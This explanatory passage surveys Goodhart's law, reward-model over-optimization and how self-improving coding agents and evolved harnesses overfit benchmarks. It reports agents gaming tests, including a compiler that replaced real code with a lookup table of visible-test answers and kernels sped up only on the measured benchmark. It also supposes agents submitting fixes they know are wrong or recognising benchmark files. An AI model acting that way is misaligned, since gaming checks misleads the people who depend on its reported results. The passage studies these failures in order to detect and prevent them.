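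Stopping tests early can reduce the amount of scoring needed. BranchCert, a rule proposed by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, tests a whole batch of candidates on tasks in one random order and reuses each of the incumbent's results for every comparison. It stops when there is enough evidence that a particular candidate meets the requirement or that none does. On recorded runs, it reached the correct decision every time, using an average of 19.4% of the scores. In live runs with a fixed budget, it completed 12 rounds while full scoring completed 4, and its final prompts gained 11.2 points on the mathematics test, compared with 5.3 for full scoring. There were only three runs of each, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

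BranchCert's guarantee applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, not to the wider population of tasks they were drawn from. A candidate could meet the requirement on the benchmark and still be no better in general. To check for this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the initial and final prompts from six recorded runs on 500 new mathematics problems each. The final prompts scored 4.9 points higher on average, and scores improved in all five runs that had promoted a candidate.

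## Goodhart's law and errors that more test tasks do not remove

A strict acceptance rule can show that a candidate really scores higher than the incumbent, but not that the higher score reflects better software. The score is a proxy for software quality, and proxy error is the mismatch between the two, such as when a scorer ignores readability. Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not proxy error.

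If the score overstates a candidate's gain by b points on average and the standard error with n tasks is σ/√n, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

√( b² + σ²/n )

With a proxy error of 3 points and a standard error of 5 points on 100 tasks, the typical error is 5.8 points. With 10,000 tasks it is 3.04 points, and adding more tasks never brings it below 3.

More tasks can even lead to worse decisions. In the earlier sign test example, 100 tasks were usually too few to detect a 2-point gain, but 10,000 would detect it more than 99% of the time. If a candidate gains those 2 points but makes the software slightly worse, the larger test makes it more likely to be promoted.

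### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. He warned that a pattern in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version implies that real performance gets worse, since a score can become a poor guide while performance still improves, but by less than the score indicates.

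*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the score equals the goal plus independent noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. The shrinkage formula for selection bias describes this case, but the noise can also come from the scorer. Suppose candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scorer's bias for or against each candidate's coding style has a standard deviation of 3. Even with unlimited tasks, only 25 / (25 + 9), or 74%, of the winner's lead is real. A sign of this variant is that quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

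Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose versions of a coding agent that write shorter patches usually introduce fewer bugs, so the loop starts to reward short patches. Cutting patches from 80 lines to 30 helps, but cutting further produces one-line patches that hide the error message without fixing the bug. The original relationship may have been only an approximation, or it may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A plot of quality against score then bends at some point, and keeping candidates within the old range restores the relationship.

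In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. Agents that explain their fixes at length may also write better fixes, because both come from understanding the bug. An instruction to write longer explanations would then lengthen the explanations without improving the fixes. To detect this, an evaluator can add the instruction to a random half of the runs and compare the fixes' quality. Unlike extremal Goodhart, this failure appears even with small changes inside the ordinary range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case that fits. A prompt change raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model imitated the expected wording, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

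Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and acts on what it knows about the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Telling a loop's proposer that only the score matters can create such an agent. The proposer might then write code that recognises the benchmark's file names and works carefully only when it sees them. Evaluators can test for this by changing which tests the agent believes will count. If its extra effort moves to those tests, the agent is responding to the measure. Tampering with the tests or their results is a more direct form of the same behaviour.

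### A hard case: retrying until the tests pass

Suppose a coding agent learns to run the visible tests after each attempt and retry until they pass. The effect of retrying depends on how often a wrong fix passes. In this invented example, an attempt at an easy task is correct 40% of the time and wrong but passing 10%. For a hard task, the figures are 2% and 10%. Every correct fix passes, and attempts are independent.

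| Per 100 tasks | Pass the visible tests | Correct | Wrong but passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Easy, up to five attempts | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Hard, one attempt | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Hard, up to five attempts | 47 | 8 | 39 |

On easy tasks, retrying nearly doubles the number of correct fixes. The score overstates the gain, but 80% of passing fixes are correct with or without retries, which looks like regressional Goodhart. If half the tasks are hard, 68% of the fixes that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 36% on the fifth and 18% on the tenth, because most of the tasks left by then are hard. The relationship between passing and being correct that held for first attempts has broken down for late ones, which is extremal Goodhart.

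The agent might also read the error messages and add a special case for every input that fails. This changes the test result without fixing the bug, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If the agent knows that the fix is wrong and submits it anyway because only the tests count, the case is adversarial. So the habit of retrying doesn't belong to any one variant, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together. Instead of choosing a label, an evaluator could learn more by comparing blind retries with retries that use the error messages, and checking both against hidden tests. Whether the habit is harmful also depends on how much harm a wrong fix does. On hard tasks, retrying adds 6 correct fixes and 29 wrong ones, so a company might prefer an agent that admits failure.

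### How researchers first measured over-optimization

The classic measurements come from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how strongly one can select for a reward model's scores before those scores become misleading. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

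One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The strength of the selection is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers P has moved from the starting distribution Q:

KL = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For best-of-n, they calculated it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this number, the gold score relative to the start followed

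R(d) = d(α − βd)

The curve rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it looks like this:

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

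In this example, choosing from only six answers gives 64% of the largest possible gain, and the decline after the peak is very slow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights step by step, they found a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

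"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. As an example of extremal Goodhart, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these curves, so one can't tell them apart from the curves alone.

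A self-improvement loop can apply more selection than a single batch with the same number of candidates. Testing eighty candidates in one batch gives d = 1.8. If the loop instead tests eight candidates in each of ten rounds and builds on every winner, the divergences can add up to as much as 12, which gives d = 3.5, past the peak of the illustrative curve. This is only a rough guide, because the same divergence had different effects in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and nobody has fitted α and β for self-modifying agents. The gold model was also only a stand-in that may share errors with the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any mismatch between people's judgments and what they want.

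Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further selection can't raise this ceiling, and it risks over-optimizing the proxy. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), as the theory predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy model. Progress is slow: if p is 1, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 37%. Still, more comparisons do help,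 because each one is a new judgment of the goal. More benchmark tasks with the same automatic scorer add no such judgments.

### Tests as targets for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured proxy error in software written by agents. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent sees a specification and a set of tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. Agents built on frontier models passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Large gaps between the two pass rates were more common on large projects. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only a small part of the variation.

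In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to find the right outputs for the visible tests, stored them in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

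Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap between visible and hidden scores as "reward hacking", but an agent can also fail the hidden tests because they are harder. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

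Another compiler shows why the kind of test matters more than the number of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision. It passes an established suite of over 900 C programs and more than 97% of the SpecBench tests that combine features in valid programs. But it accepted many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice, so it scored 83.3% on the hidden tests overall. A handful of invalid programs would have revealed the problem, but the suite it was developed against checks only valid ones, and adding a thousand more of those would not have helped.

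An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper, followed agents that repeatedly optimized small GPU programs called kernels. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran by itself, while a hidden test measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a faster kernel but no faster training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This share includes tasks where training speed stayed the same as well as those where it fell. Some of the increase may come from kernels that only became faster after step 10. When the agents were asked to review their own work for cheating whenever the score improved, the rate of such empty gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another benchmark.

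The best counterexample comes from the same company, Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days. Each version had access only to public scores while working on a task, but the loop promoted versions by their solutions' scores on private data. It accepted seven of 99 proposals. The final version beat the original on four outside benchmarks. On kernel tasks that the loop had never used, the final version's rate of reward hacking was 32%, compared with 55% for the original and 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

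Selecting on private results favours agents that don't overfit the public score, which may explain the improvement. However, the seventh promoted version had a higher grade than the fifth but did worse on two of the four outside benchmarks, a possible sign of over-optimization. Those two benchmarks had three runs per task, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Does more selection eventually harm the goal?

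These results do not support the stronger claim that enough selection on any imperfect proxy will make things worse, although people often cite Goodhart's law for it. The argument for that claim depends on four premises.

1. The score ranks some candidates differently from the goal.
2. Stronger selection favours candidates with higher scores, including those whose scores exceed their merit.
3. Among the candidates the loop could reach, those with the very highest scores are worse by the goal than some with lower scores.
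4. The loop selects strongly enough to find them, and nobody changes the score or stops the loop first.

The goal then declines from some point on. Premises 1 and 2 are nearly always true, but alone they imply only that the score overstates the gain. The disagreement is about the other two premises.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the proxy being imperfect. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every candidate correctly. With independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality also keeps rising with the score. The paper reviews research in which true performance rose steadily, peaked and fell, fell from the start, or fell and then recovered.

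But premise 3 can hold without any cheating. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop with a time limit on each task can accept a series of changes that each raise the score and lower true performance. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, but all too slowly to count. Each change makes it fast on one of them and unable to solve another. After ten changes, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. A longer time limit would reveal the decline.

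The main objection to premise 4 is that moderate selection usually improves both the score and the goal. That happened in the early part of the reward-model curves and in the eight-day run of Srikanth and colleagues. A loop that tests a few dozen candidates may stop long before further selection harms the goal. This is less reassuring for loops with many rounds or with proposers that can find exploits quickly, since the lookup-table compiler took only one search.

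### How heavy the tails of the error are

Whether extreme selection helps also depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, assumed independent of V. They study the average true quality of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t.

A light-tailed error, such as a normal one, is very rarely extreme. If its tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as t rises. A heavy-tailed error is extreme much more often. If its tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of V, average quality returns to its level without selection as t rises, because a very high score is then almost always due to a huge error.

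The difference can be large. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, a candidate's expected quality is 5 at a score of 10 and 10 at a score of 20. If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, expected quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20.

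Keeping the model close to the starting model doesn't solve the problem. If the model gives an answer with a score of one million once in a million times, that answer raises the average score by 1, yet it hardly changes the KL divergence if the tail is heavy. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n.

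Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two open reward models they tested, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because errors in practice aren't independent of quality. In one of their examples, only candidates of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then all go to middling candidates, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

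For a coding benchmark, dependence is probably the bigger concern. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its error can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but the lookup-table compiler still got a nearly perfect score despite having no ability. Heavy tails matter more for scores without an upper limit, such as trading profits. Capping such a score prevents the heavy-tail failure, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

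### When a proxy is safe at any level of selection

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how strongly a system optimizes it. They call a proxy hackable relative to a goal if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

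Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never scores one set of rooms above another that is worth more. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. They prove that a proxy that doesn't score all policies equally is unhackable only if it ranks policies the same way the goal does. This holds even if the robot is limited to nearly optimal policies, because when the rankings differ, small changes to the probabilities can always produce two policies that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite order.

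If the number of policies is finite and they differ in more than one direction, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. This result is the more relevant one because a loop compares only a finite number of candidates. But it doesn't identify which proxy is safe. With 80 candidates, the benchmark must not reverse the goal's ranking of any of the 3,160 pairs, and checking that would require knowing the goal's ranking.

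The definition is also very strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the loop would never encounter that pair or the loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable proxies need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition that is closer to what matters in practice. It counts optimization as hacking only if the proxy was correlated with the goal under the starting policy and the optimized policy does worse on the goal than the starting policy did.

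A team can check for this kind of decline without proving anything about its proxy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing a sample of tasks, having experts judge the agent's work on them, and checking whether the score still matches their judgments as the score rises. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and experts consider 90% of the passing fixes correct, which makes 54 good fixes. A later version that passes on 75 produces more good fixes only if more than 72% of its passing fixes are correct. If the true share has fallen to 70%, judging 100 passing fixes from each version would almost certainly reveal the drop from 90%, but confidently distinguishing 70% from 72% would take at least 2,000 judgments.

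## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and changed test formats

Expert judgments can show whether a higher score still goes with better fixes, but only for the kind of tasks the experts looked at. A team that wants to use an agent more widely needs to know which of three claims its score supports:

1. The agent solves the tasks in the test.
2. It solves new tasks from the same benchmark.
3. It solves the same tasks when the benchmark presents them differently.

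Suppose a proposer adds a line to a coding agent's prompt. If the line names the library version that one particular bug requires, it helps only with that bug. If it tells the agent to start with the first file listed in the bug report, it may also help on new tasks, as long as the benchmark always lists the faulty file first. That advantage disappears when someone shuffles the list. Advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it could help on the original tasks, on new tasks, and when the test format changes.

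Held-out tasks test the second claim, and a changed format tests the third. Whether the tasks resemble real work is a separate question.

### Extra attempts that look like a better design

A loop that keeps testing its agent on the same tasks also gives the agent more chances to solve them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reported improvement comes from these extra chances. They ran a loop called AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. AHE starts from a harness with a single command-line tool. In each round, a model reads the logs of all the tasks and rewrites the harness they share.

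Wang and colleagues gave AHE five attempts per task and compared it with three other methods on the same budget. Repeated sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but each attempt builds on a summary of the one before. Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task. The scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each. Pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts or of the one answer a method selects, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

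| Method | Pass@1 without unit tests | Pass@1 with unit tests | Pass@5 with unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| AHE, one shared harness | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The gap between 69.7% for the evolved harness and 82.0% for repeated sampling overstates the advantage of repeated sampling. With unit tests available, repeated sampling keeps any attempt that passes, so its pass@1 is effectively a pass@5. It is fairer to compare its 82.0% with AHE's 79.0%, which is only 3 points lower. Repeated sampling also needs five attempts and a set of unit tests for every new task, whereas a better harness would help on the first attempt.

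But the evolved harness raised the first-attempt success rate (pass@1) by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, even though the loop had solved 79.0% of the tasks at some point.

Extra attempts can produce this pattern without any improvement in the harness. Suppose an agent always solves 60 out of 100 tasks, has a 30% chance of solving each of another 20 on any attempt, and never solves the rest. It solves 66 tasks on average in one attempt, but about 77 at least once in five attempts. A loop could make a useless edit before each attempt, count every task that any version had solved, and report a gain of about 11 points.

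A harness can also build extra attempts into its own code, as the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Such a harness scores higher on new tasks too, so testing on held-out tasks doesn't show whether the gain comes from the extra attempts. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) therefore separates gains due to extra model calls from improvements at a fixed budget. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) compares budgets for an agent that answers questions by searching. With a limit of 15 search and reading steps, the optimized harness scored 28.6%, 0.2 points more than the original harness with a limit of 30, and took 26% fewer steps.

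Wang and colleagues also tested AHE on new tasks. They used 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks for the search, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Doubling the budget for Opus didn't help.

They interpret this as severe overfitting, but AHE had gained only about 2 points even on tasks it was allowed to learn from, so it seems to have found few improvements of any kind. The test is also small. If the old and new harnesses get different results in 20% of cases, and the six combinations of model and run are independent, the standard error of the average change is about 3 points. The test could therefore have missed a real gain of 5 points.

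The results were weak partly because many of the edits, though sensible, were useful only for one task, especially when each task had its own harness. In a task that involved building a compiler, for instance, the agent had lost time by installing the wrong version of the proof assistant Coq, so the new harness specified the right one. Wang and colleagues point out that a competent agent could often rediscover such facts within one attempt. The hardest tasks, which required difficult reasoning, remained unsolved.

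### Games where rewriting the harness helped

Harness scaling did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Wang and colleagues let agents write new tools, notes and instructions while they played the 25 public games. With Claude Opus 4.8, these agents scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for agents whose harness stayed fixed. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Both gains are about 80%.

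In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had trouble telling symbols apart visually. When it could change only its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and completed all six levels in 256 moves. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times in total, so a tool, once written, helped with many moves.

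The scoring makes these gains look larger because it squares the ratio of human moves to the agent's moves. The average number of levels completed rose by about 40% for both models, from 4.5 to 6.2 for Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 for Terra. The 2,000-move budget doesn't count reasoning or the use of self-written tools, so the agents that changed their harness may have used more computation.

Both methods had 12 hours on five longer games from EdgeBench. Harness scaling raised the average score by 13% with Opus and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall.

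Wang and colleagues suggest that evolution works better in these games because they are unfamiliar, leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a command line is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. But Wang and colleagues scored each agent on the same game it had adapted its harness to, so these results support only the first claim and don't show that a harness developed for one game would help in another.

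### Gains on held-out tasks

The best evidence that evolved harnesses can help on new tasks comes from *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their system, HarnessCompass, started with a minimal harness, evolved it on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and kept the other 450 for the final test. It used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

| Harness | 50 evolution tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Rounds |
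|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

AHE kept about a third of its gain on the held-out tasks, while HarnessCompass kept almost three quarters. If the old and new harnesses each attempt every task once and get different results on a quarter of them, the standard error of the gain is about 2.3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain, but it could explain AHE's 3.1-point gain.

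HarnessCompass differs mainly in restricting what the proposer may write. It rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or private function, and any code triggered by words found only in certain tasks. Advice must state when it applies, in terms an agent can check on an unfamiliar task. This rule alone raised the held-out score by 6.8 points to 58.4%, out of a total gain of 8.8 points.

HarnessCompass also asks the agent what made the harness hard to use. Adding this feedback raised the score on the evolution tasks from 62.0% to 66.0%, but lowered the held-out score from 58.4% to 55.8%. The change would have seemed like an improvement if it had been tested only on the evolution tasks. The complete system reached a held-out score of 60.4% by developing code changes and written advice separately and then merging the useful parts.

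The finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6%, even though that model wasn't used to evolve the harness.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried to prevent overfitting by varying the tasks. Each of five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks that ranged from software repair to customer service at a bank. The same model solved the tasks and rewrote its own harness, which began as a 49-line program. A shrinking limit on new lines of code discouraged large edits in later rounds. Xu then compared the starting and final harnesses on separate tasks from the same benchmarks:

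| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 points (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of three runs | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 points (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 points (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 points (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Luna's harness shortened long conversations by deleting older messages, sometimes including the user's request. Tasks then took longer because the model lacked information it needed. Luna concluded that it was repeating useless attempts and deleted even more, cutting the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. Xu's loop accepted any new version that ran without errors, without comparing its score to the old version's. Even a simple performance check might have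 stopped this decline.

On five other benchmarks, the harness evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score by 12.5 points. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness passed all search results to the model, and on 65 of the 100 tasks the program stopped because there was too much text. The evolved harness shortened the results, and the model solved 57 of those 65 tasks. The average gain on the remaining four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

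For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the improvement came from avoiding crashes and timeouts. That helps on any benchmark, but engineers had already built it into existing harnesses. The evolved harness did about as well as Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. The GLM-5.3 result is better evidence that evolution can do more than repair a crude program, because more than half the gain came from tasks where the starting harness had finished normally with a wrong answer.

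Other loops have also improved scores on held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports gains on all seven benchmarks tested with a loop called HarnessBank, and *DarwinX* (2026) reports a 7.3-point gain on a set of command-line tasks. Transfer to a different benchmark is less reliable, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's mixed results suggested. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that gains on similar new tasks often weakened on tasks from a different distribution.

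*Harmony Harness* (2026) tested one possible remedy on two secure-programming benchmarks: keeping the general and benchmark-specific parts of a harness separate and moving only the general part. Harnesses produced by a loop called Meta-Harness scored below the starting point when moved to the other benchmark (39.3% versus 42.9%, and 36.7% versus 46.7%), while Harmony Harness scored 57.1% and 70.0%. Judging from these percentages, the test sets probably had about 28 and 30 tasks. If so, Meta-Harness's smaller drop was a single task, but Harmony Harness led it by five tasks on one benchmark and ten on the other.

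### Shortcuts that new tasks share

Held-out tasks can't expose a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A task-specific shortcut, such as opening a known document whenever a certain question number appears, fails on a new question. A benchmark-wide shortcut, such as preferring option C because a multiple-choice benchmark often puts the right answer there, raises the score on both search tasks and held-out tasks.

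Zhu and colleagues found a pattern in OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, that could allow a shortcut across the whole benchmark. Answering the questions often requires knowing whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars. In the text version of the documents, 95.2% of the lines that specify units come immediately before a table. A harness could learn to look for units only there, and testing it on new questions about the same documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

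An adaptation to a benchmark is a shortcut if it relies on something that solving the task doesn't require. Keeping track of units is not a shortcut, because a correct answer depends on them, and neither is putting the answer in the format the scorer accepts. Whether an adaptation counts as a shortcut can depend on where a company will use the agent. If the company's software guarantees that units always appear before a table, it is reasonable for the agent to look for them there. Without that guarantee, relying on their position is a case of causal Goodhart, because the position correlates with correct answers but doesn't cause them.

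The same problem can arise when the proposer is a stronger model than the agent, because it may write what it knows about the benchmark into the harness. In one set of experiments in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain on average. Some harnesses contained fixed recipes based on how the benchmark's questions were constructed, and the most extreme harnesses no longer called the language model. The recipes could still work on held-out questions constructed the same way.

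### How CHASE changes the test

Zhu and colleagues look for benchmark-wide shortcuts with CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), a method that changes the test format while keeping the tasks and answers fixed. One agent, the proposer, edits the harness, and another, the challenger, tries to find a format in which the edited harness loses its advantage over the original.

Each round works as follows:

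1. The proposer writes new versions of the harness. CHASE selects the one with the highest score that also keeps its gain under every format change already on a list.
2. The challenger suggests new format changes, such as a different order for the fields in a tool's output.
3. A program checks that each change leaves the questions, answers, available information and scoring rules intact.
4. CHASE tries up to two of the changes on one set of tasks and retests the more damaging one on another set. If enough of the gain disappears there, the change joins the list.

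CHASE measures the damage by comparing gains instead of raw scores:

lost gain = (new score − original score, usual format)
− (new score − original score, changed format)

If the changed format is harder and lowers both scores equally, the lost gain is zero. A positive value suggests that the new harness depends on the usual format more than the original did. In most experiments, CHASE allowed a loss of up to 5 points before rejecting a version.

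The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts and could therefore remove them. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a loop that already uses held-out tasks to choose its final harness. The scores on 208 tasks that neither method had used were:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
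| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve would have ranked higher on the usual score, although CHASE did twice as well without the shortcuts. HarnessEvolve lost 8.7 points of its gain (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the shortcuts were planted, this result shows that the method can work, but not how often real benchmarks contain shortcuts this strong.

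The results on OfficeQA are less clear. In the first round, one format change turned a gain of 8.2 points into a loss of 5.1 on the 49 questions used for evolution. But on 76 questions not used for evolution, the final harnesses from both methods gained slightly more under the changed format than under the usual one (2.6 points versus 1.3 for HarnessEvolve, and 3.5 versus 0.9 for CHASE). These differences are too small to show whether either method found a real improvement or a shortcut.

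Zhu and colleagues also ran their own version of HarnessCompass on OfficeQA. It scored 64.0% on the unused questions, below the original harness's 68.0%, so forbidding task-specific edits evidently doesn't guarantee that the remaining edits help.

### How much 21 tasks can show

Zhu and colleagues then tested CHASE on 51 difficult software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, using 30 for development and 21 for the final comparison. The format change put tags around the bug report and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. Neither change affects what the agent has to do.

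Each harness attempted the 21 tasks five times in each format. HarnessEvolve's gain over the original harness fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. In numbers of successful attempts, out of 105, the results were:

| Harness | Usual format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve appeared to lose more than half its gain over the original harness, but the change amounts to five attempts, since HarnessEvolve lost four successes and the original harness gained one. Even if the agent had either a 10% or a 90% chance of solving each task, random variation between attempts would give this change a standard error of about six attempts, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the differences in score between CHASE and HarnessEvolve also include zero.

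The development tasks show how unstable the measurement is. CHASE tested an earlier version of its harness under the same format change on two sets of ten tasks. The harness's gain rose by 16 points on one set and fell by 16 on the other. CHASE used the set where the gain fell to judge the change, so it listed the change as damaging.

The comparison also favours CHASE because its final harness was selected to withstand this format change, while HarnessEvolve had no earlier exposure to it. A fairer test would use a change that was new to both.

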